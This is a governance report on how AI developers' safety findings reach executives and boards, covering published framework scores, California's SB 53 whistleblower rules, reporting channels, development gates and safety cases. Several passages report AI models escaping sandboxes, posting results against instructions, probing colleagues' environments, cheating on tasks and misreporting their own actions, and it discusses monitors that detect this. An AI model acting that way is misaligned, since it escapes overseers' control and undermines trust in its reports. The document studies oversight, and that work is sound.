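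Naming an officer solves part of the handover problem, because staff then know whom to tell. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not establish whether the officer was there to own the risk or to question its owners. Anthropic's appointments do not settle the question. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. People in those jobs understand the research and can stop it, but they also have reasons to want it to go ahead.

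Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on its protections. Colleagues and outside experts could comment, but the company had no standing committee to challenge the reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors.

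Before a release went ahead, the trust received the decision along with the Safeguards Report and any internal and external feedback. This is a useful protection against details being lost in summaries, since the trustees could compare management's decision with what staff had written, if they had the time and technical knowledge.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It removed the unilateral commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces back to the first version. It also introduced Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its case about the risks from its models.

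These changes make the board's job harder. Directors can ask whether the company has a safeguard that its policy requires at a given capability level, but if management instead argues that the risk is low, they have to judge the argument. To do that, they need help from someone who has tried to find flaws in it.

In Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, a forerunner of the Risk Reports, staff argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work. An internal team that specialises in finding weaknesses in the company's safety arguments reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organisation. The internal reviewers had access to more information than METR, but they worked for the company whose argument they were testing.

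Reviewers can do more with this format than with a score. If the invented company had written such a report and claimed that its monitoring would stop any outside connection, a reviewer could cite the 14 runs against that claim. The writers would then have to repair the argument or admit that the risk was higher. The format's weakness is that the writers choose the structure of the case, so a reviewer can check every listed assumption and still miss one that the writers never stated.

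Anthropic has since strengthened the provisions for external review in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the company, version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers the company selects. The company must also brief the trust regularly. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, has separate provisions on how staff prepare Risk Reports, what the company may redact, and what access and time outside reviewers get.

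The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they come closer to providing an independent second route for findings than a committee of employees could. But both routes start with Anthropic's staff, who write the Risk Report. Unless the reviewers can talk to engineers or examine logs, their review will also miss any finding that isn't in the report.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

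The other large developers publish less about how they report findings internally. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named the company's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, along with Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet and work well, but outsiders can no longer tell who reviews a finding. The SaferAI researchers identified neither a designated challenger nor a board committee in the text.

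Google DeepMind's policy requires staff to build a safety case, an argument that a model's risk is acceptable, when the model reaches certain capability levels. The newer version says the case "may be updated" if monitoring after release makes this necessary, whereas the older version said it would be. An audit team with a new finding can therefore still ask to reopen the question, but no longer has a right to.

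Meta's framework mentions a leadership team with a role in risk decisions. Leaders from several disciplines take part, and outside experts contribute "where relevant". Meta also describes workshops and periodic exercises in which experts work out how a model could lead to a catastrophe. A surprising result could be raised in such an exercise, but Meta does not specify how often they happen. The study scored Meta 0% on having a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

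Microsoft is clearer about who is responsible for a risk. It gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risks, and it has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though the framework does not define that officer's duties well. It is also the only one of the five companies that refers explicitly to independent internal audit.

The reference does not specify what the auditors examine. They might test whether dangerous-capability evaluations and security controls work, or only whether staff completed the required steps. In the second case, a Microsoft auditor could confirm that the responsible executive had approved a release but never check whether the executive had heard about the fault. Microsoft also describes almost no role for the board in individual AI decisions, although the auditors' reports could give it one.

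Two arrangements at other companies would be easy to copy. At Amazon, the team that runs an evaluation reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. If the vice president fails to act on the result, two other people still know about it. G42 promises internal reports on its evaluations at least every six months to its Frontier AI Governance Board and executive committee, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Because these reports have a deadline, the recipients will notice if one is missing, whereas they have no set date by which to expect a warning that somebody failed to pass on.

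### How the published rules score

The SaferAI study compares these rules across 12 companies. Its researchers graded each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 10% for a bare mention, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher graded the criteria on governance first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

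Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Four of the criteria are directly relevant to whether a finding reaches someone who can act on it.

| Company | Risk reporting to senior management and the board | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | Board committee overseeing risk decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
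| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

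The median is 25% for reporting, 10% for challenge and 0% for internal audit. Companies are more willing to promise that someone will write a report than that someone will challenge it, but an unchallenged report can reach the board with errors in it. Few companies promise that an independent person will check whether the system works.

No company does well in all four columns. OpenAI has a strong committee at the top but no described internal auditor to give it independent information. Microsoft has internal auditors but no described challenge to management. NVIDIA scored 50% for challenge, partly for interviewing engineering teams about capabilities and threats. Those interviews let risk staff hear about a problem before a manager has summarised it.

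AI companies could have better governance rules. A company that copied the best provision in the industry on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Most of these provisions come from older industries, so a low score here is harder to excuse than a low score on measuring loss-of-control risk, which has no settled method.

The scores are based on what companies publish, and their actual practice may be better or worse. Google DeepMind may have better internal reporting than its 25% suggests, since a company loses points for describing its councils vaguely. But xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also graded whether a company promises a process, not how good the process is, so a safety committee with no time to read its papers would score the same as a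 diligent one.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, so a reader should give G42's position less weight. The connection doesn't make the scores wrong, and the researchers disclose it and publish their reasoning for every grade. Small differences between scores also mean little, because one grader could easily give 25% where another would give 50%.

Some of these scores are dated. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the company's Risk Reports and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers. It also marked Anthropic down for having no designated risk committee on its board, but the company's 2026 share-sale filing lists one. OpenAI's score will need revisiting when the company publishes its new Preparedness Framework. Detailed rules have not guaranteed that warnings get through. A later section describes an escalation that failed in mid-2026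 at a company that had such rules.

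## How staff report concerns, and what happens to the reports

Staff notice things that auditors did not choose to examine, often long before an audit begins, and the company learns of them only if somebody speaks up. In the invented company, the engineer who saw a model sending requests out of its sealed test environment told the team lead but took it no further. In the earlier example with three handovers, about 51% of warnings reach the board. If engineers mention only half of their concerns, the figure falls to about 26%.

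### Six routes

| Route | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Almost any concern, especially one that a colleague can fix today | The manager may lack authority, or may have caused the problem |
| Incident or near-miss report | Something went wrong, or nearly did | Everyone may assume that somebody else will judge how serious it was |
| Report of non-compliance with the safety framework | The company seems to be breaking its own published rules | Little use if the rules don't cover the problem |
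| Anonymous channel | The reporter fears the consequences of giving a name | Details in the report can still identify the reporter |
| The board or one of its committees | Executives are involved, or have already dismissed the concern | Directors work part-time and need someone to investigate for them |
| A regulator | The company has not acted, or may have broken the law | Usually too slow to stop a test that is running now |

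A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The stray requests would be one if they reached only a public server for software packages. Unlike a remark to the team lead, a near-miss report from the engineer would have created a record with a time and a case number. A non-compliance report would have been even harder to dismiss, because its reader would have to decide whether the run broke the rule on outside connections, even if the traffic looked harmless.

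### One report from receipt to closure

Suppose the engineer finds the model still sending requests the next morning and files an anonymous report. The reporting software gives the engineer a case number and a password, so investigators can exchange messages with the engineer without learning their name. The investigators' first message should ask for anything that might soon disappear, such as the run's identifier and the location of its logs.

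The triage officer, who sorts incoming reports, first decides whether harm may still be happening. In this case it may be, so the officer phones a manager who can stop the run and waits until later to address why nobody stopped it. The officer also decides who must not see the report. This one concerns the research director's weekly summaries, so the director should not read it or choose the investigator.

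An anonymous report can still reveal who made it. If only four people were on shift, anyone who reads a description of the logs knows the reporter is one of them. The officer can pass on the network addresses and times, which the monitoring system also holds, and withhold the reporter's own account of the night. The investigator can interview all four people in the same way, so that the list of interviews doesn't show who made the report.

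The investigator secures the logs before the team hears about the inquiry, compares them with the rule, and asks each person in the chain what they knew and whom they told. She finds that the run broke the rule and that the weekly summary omitted the traffic. The company then tells the engineer, through the channel, that it has stopped the run, confirmed the breach and is changing who receives alerts. It may have to withhold some results, such as whether it disciplined a colleague, but it can say that it is doing so. If the investigator had found no breach, she should have explained why to the engineer, who might have evidence that she lacks.

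Before a case closes, someone has to be responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and a person outside the team has to check the fix. If the company decides to leave the problem unfixed, a named manager should sign a risk acceptance. Otherwise, a case may be marked closed only because people have stopped talking about it. If the person who raised the concern gave their name, the triage officer should also check six and twelve months later whether they have had a poor appraisal, an unwanted transfer or a dismissal that nobody can explain.

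### What California's SB 53 requires

California requires parts of this procedure by law. SB 53, its law on frontier AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. The ban on retaliation applies to both, but only large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel.

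The new protections are for a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
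- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or use of the model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

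SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover an engineer whose job is to watch test runs for escapes, but they may not cover a colleague from another team who happens to read the same log. That colleague can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Covered employees may take a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

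The second ground will often be easier to use. An engineer would find it hard to argue that a few requests for a missing software package endangered 50 lives. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the developer has promised in that framework to suspend any test in which a model gets past the network block, and lets such a test continue, the engineer can report the violation without arguing that anyone was in danger.

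A large developer must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report either kind of concern anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

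Directors receive the disclosures themselves, not a summary that has been shortened at each level of the company. However, the disclosures may take up to a quarter to reach them, and a training run could finish before then. The law also does not require directors to discuss what they receive.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. It must tell covered employees about these rights, for example with a permanent notice at work or a yearly written notice that they acknowledge. An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can halt the retaliation while the case continues,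 and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

SB 53 does not include journalists or outside evaluators in its list of recipients for staff reports. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to its rules on frameworks, published statements and incident reports. The part on employees has no fine of its own, so if a company's reporting channel does not work in practice, this may come to light only when somebody sues. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which may give outsiders a first idea of how much staff use the official route.

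### The EU Code and the companies' own policies

The EU Code of Practice has less detail on procedure and focuses more on results. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists signs of one. In a company with such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. The people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company also reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

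The Code offers these as examples, so a signatory could argue that its culture is healthy without running a survey. Under the Code, an unused channel is still a bad sign, whereas a company in California can comply with SB 53 even if nobody uses its channel.

Some developers published rules for reporting concerns before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, with an anonymous hotline, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework directs reports of non-compliance to that policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and provided for a way to reach directors with reports about the officer. The officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. xAI's framework of August 2025 mentioned only protection for employees who tell government agencies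 about imminent threats to public safety.

Anthropic's rules were the most specific of the three on how a report reaches the board. Their weakness was that the officer who received reports had a stake in the research. A complaint about a rushed training run would go to him because it would not count as a complaint about him.

OpenAI's policy followed a dispute over its contracts. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. The company released former employees from the promise. The next month, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid effective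 oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. A California State Assembly committee analysis later quoted the letter in support of SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

### The warnings about test monitoring

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the full article, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, the executives replied to the warning that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols.

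The reporters saw messages containing the warnings. The two employees spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. They said staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised that it needed to move faster. His quoted remarks do not address the e-mails. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

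Executives did answer the employees whom the headline describes as ignored. On this account, the warning reached people who could act, and they put the schedule first. Another channel to the same executives would not have fixed this. The failure in the invented company was different, because the vice president never heard about the traffic. A written risk acceptance might have helped more. Someone would have had to sign a statement that testing would continue with weak monitoring, and a director could have compared it with the board's limits. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the board.

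Outside security researchers described similar trouble. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for such reports. The flaw exposed users' private chat logs on a compromised device. Wardle said the report stalled until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They responded, OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the foundation received $500.

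Pusateri said that OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws reported by independent researchers. If Wardle is right, the engineers were willing to fix the problem but the triage failed, and most people who file a report don't know anyone at the company they could contact directly.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The alleged violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, which is based on an AFP report. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR.

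Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property and called the stated reason for his dismissal a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

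Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. The letter also defends the other two. It says that Korbak tried to follow internal policies as they stood during the Hugging Face investigation, when they were still developing, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

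OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told the US public broadcaster NPR, whose article KJZZ republished, that all three had broken its policies more than once. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

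The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI said that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that such work was part of it. The two sides disagree about whether those contacts broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the dismissals. All three had been posting publicly about AI risk for weeks. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. That supports the company's claim that it tolerates criticism, although a company that had lost patience with its critics might also have looked for a different reason to dismiss them. Without the dates, the messages and the policies in force at the time, an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

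SB 53 would only partly help the three. METR is not on the law's list of recipients, so a disclosure to METR isn't protected, even if a manager had approved it. If one of the three was a covered employee, had also made a protected report to a manager, and could show that the report contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would move to OpenAI. The company would then have to give in court the specific reasons it now keeps private.

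The dispute affects colleagues whichever side is right. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. The claim is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but staff who hear two incompatible stories and no specifics have reason to be careful. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without reopening the three cases. Before it dismisses someone who works on safety, it could also have someone outside that person's reporting line review the decision, and it could give its reasons in writing.

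### Why people stay silent

Employees stay silent about concerns for several reasons, and fear of dismissal is perhaps not the main one. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. They worried about being seen as a troublemaker, damaging a relationship or being punished, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. A ban on retaliation addresses the fear of punishment, but it does little for employees who expect their reports to be ignored.

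Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that people also follow unspoken rules about speaking to superiors: don't go over the boss's head, don't embarrass the boss in front of others, and don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The last rule is especially harmful in AI research, where the first sign of trouble may be a few odd lines in a log. An engineer who waits until the cause is clear may not report the problem until the run is over. A company can make reporting easier by asking for near-miss reports that need no explanation, and by publishing cases in which a vague report turned out to matter.

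This research comes mostly from ordinary workplaces. Staff at AI developers could be more or less likely to report concerns than staff elsewhere, because many joined out of worry about AI risk, but many also own shares whose value may depend on the next release.

### Signs that a channel works

The number of reports is easy to collect but also easy to misread. In a study of hospital units, Edmondson (1996) found that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, probably because their nurses felt safer admitting them. Stubben and Welch (2020) found that US companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer legal problems. Still, an AI developer with thousands of staff and no reports in a year should suspect a problem with its reporting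 channel before concluding that staff have no concerns.

An anonymous survey can estimate how many concerns go unreported. Suppose 1,000 employees answer, and 120 of them saw something in the past year that they thought the company should know about. If 30 of those told someone in authority, the company is hearing from a quarter of the people with something to report. If the official channels recorded only 12 of the 30 reports, the other 18 went to managers, who may not have passed them on. The survey should also ask why the remaining 90 people kept quiet, because a company would address fear differently from not knowing where to go. The survey will miss people who have left, who may have the most to tell, so exit interviews should include the same questions.

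Average response times can hide long delays on serious reports. If a company answers nine reports in two days and the tenth in 60, the median is two days and the mean is about eight. The tenth report may be the one that accuses an executive. Directors should therefore see the longest response times as well as the typical one. They should also see what share of reports led to a change, how often reporters contested the outcome, and how many of the reporters who gave their names still work at the company a year later. Internal auditors can also send a test report through the channel, with one director's knowledge, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who could stop a training run.

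## How audit results enter decisions about research

A warning that reaches the right executive achieves little if the training run continues while she considers it. Companies can prevent this with gates, which are points in research or development where work must stop until stated conditions are met. For each gate, the company decides in advance what evidence is required, who makes the decision, who else may stop the work, and what happens if nobody has decided by the deadline.

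### Six gates

The company with the stray network requests might set its gates like this.

| Gate | Evidence due | Who decides | Who else may stop the work | Default if a finding is unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project proposal | First failure analysis; list of the tools and access the system will need | Research lead | Head of safety | The project gets no computing time |
| Large training run | Argument that the run is safe, with a written objection; tests of the sandbox and monitoring | Head of research | Head of safety, chief scientist | The run does not start |
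| Checkpoints during the run | Tests of saved copies of the model; list of open alerts | Leader of the run | Person on shift, head of safety | The run pauses |
| Internal deployment | Model audit; test of monitoring on the company's real systems | Executive responsible for internal tools | Heads of safety and security | The model stays in the sandbox |
| Release | Updated model audit; record of internal use; tests of safeguards | Chief executive, advised by the safety committee | Board committee | Customers keep the old model |
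| Review after an incident | Logs, probable cause, test of the repair | An executive outside the affected team | Head of safety, board committee | Similar work stays paused |

The default, which applies if no one decides by the deadline, probably matters more than anything else in the table. Suppose the auditors report that the model gets around the block on outside connections, and the executive who must decide by Friday is travelling. If the default is to go ahead, the two teams waiting for the model receive it on Monday, and the auditors have to chase her for a decision. If the default is to keep the model in the sandbox until she decides, the two teams will chase her instead, and they probably have more influence than the auditors.

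Even a weak audit finding can hold up good research while the finding waits to be read. The auditors therefore need deadlines too, and the executive must be able to overrule them in writing.

One person should be able to stop a run, since a mistaken stop may lose only a few hours. Restarting it requires more evidence and the involvement of someone outside the team, because the team wants the run to continue. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists how quickly to resume training among the safety decisions that OpenAI's staff made after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The group argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must be accountable for these decisions.

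Published rules are more specific about tests than about what happens by default. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies it compared set conditions for halting development and usually called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. The company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, which leaves open who has to sign off on them. The research stage also begins after somebody has chosen the project, when its design is already harder to change.

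Many gates apply only to extreme risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people by the thousand, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. A model fetching a forbidden software package falls far below that threshold, so misbehaviour needs separate gates. In 2026, OpenAI held back two models because of their behaviour, but said little about the rule it applied in either case.

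### Safety cases before training

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. The documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible and specific to a given context.

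*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions about development, including training, as well as deployment. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. A safety case is harder to make before training because nobody can test the model yet, so much of the argument has to rest on the sandbox, the monitoring and the results of earlier runs.

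A good safety case consists of claims that can fail separately. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, which is examining OpenAI's models from inside the company, will assess four such claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In the invented company, the exercises that gave full marks for a program built with a forbidden package would be evidence against the first claim, even if no model had yet escaped.

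The fullest account of OpenAI's procedure is Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A person from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
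4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

Auditors and oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee are to have enough access to check the case. The engineer's company lacked something like this. With it, the run would have stopped even though the vice president never heard about the traffic.

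The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. A company that counts only successful escapes won't learn that its model is trying to escape until an attempt succeeds.

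OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in September, and wrote in November that it had introduced them. It has not said whether anyone has used a veto. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice but still not make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### A model withdrawn from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. For example, it got around its sandbox to post results publicly after staff had told it to use only the company's Slack.

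OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Limited access resumed several weeks before the company published its account.

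Here a finding stopped the work, led to repairs and set the test for restarting. But OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause, how long it lasted or what result would have kept the model out of use. The replay used failures the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones. The low-severity misses included a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which a security team might have rated more severe. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, even though their own work is waiting.

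An audit finding about one kind of work should prompt someone to check where else the same weakness exists. OpenAI was slow to do this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered all other work with tools. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation. A gate for each project does not require anyone to check for the same weakness in other work.

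### A cancelled release

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

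This is the clearest of the four decisions, since the company named the findings and gave up a release because of them, but it was also a fairly easy one. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its users is a worse product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons not to release it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted and auditors distrusted.

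### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under Anthropic's earlier scaling policy, the company would pause by default if its safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed this default in February 2026 and left management to justify its decisions in the Risk Reports.

The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose ground to less careful competitors without making anyone safer. OpenAI later made a similar point, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. A pledge can also make the evidence less reliable, because it creates the incentive Schuett described to judge the safeguards good enough.

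The argument against the new policy is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A researcher who thought the safeguards inadequate could cite a rule under the old policy, but now has to persuade people who want to continue and who can always reply that competitors will go ahead anyway. Later versions of the policy strengthened outside review of the Risk Reports, which improves that debate but does not restore pausing as the default when safeguards are inadequate.

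OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that one company can stop some of its training for about two weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could do so for six months. By September, Dario Amodei was calling for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, coordinated with government help. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. OpenAI later proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before passing shared capability thresholds, but did not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

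### Who owns a finding

Between gates, ordinary management has to make sure that findings are acted on. Each finding needs a named owner and a deadline, because if it is assigned to "the research organisation", no particular person is responsible for it. Goryachev (2026), in a blog post based on Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and spread its biological and cyber evaluations across other teams. This could bring the evaluators closer to the people who can fix a fault, but it could also leave findings that concern several teams without an owner. The public evidence does not show which has happened.

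The owner of a finding also needs time and computing power to fix it. Suppose audits produce 12 findings a month, each takes five engineer-days to fix, and the company reserves 40 engineer-days a month for repairs. The team can close eight findings, so the backlog grows by four a month and reaches 24 after half a year. The company has then accepted 24 risks without anyone's formal approval. If it required a written risk acceptance with an expiry date, a manager would at least have to choose which repairs to postpone.

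After an incident, investigators should look for causes before deciding whether anyone is to blame, since people who expect punishment are slower to hand over logs. OpenAI's September guidelines call for experiments that remove or change parts of the training to find out what produced the misbehaviour. Bu adds that the company is to update staff regularly, let them request the original transcripts, and publish its conclusions. The guidelines also make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for the safety case and any incident response, and performance reviews are to take this into account. A leader who loses a bonus for every incident has a reason to record fewer, so it would be safer for the company to reward early reporting and finished repairs.

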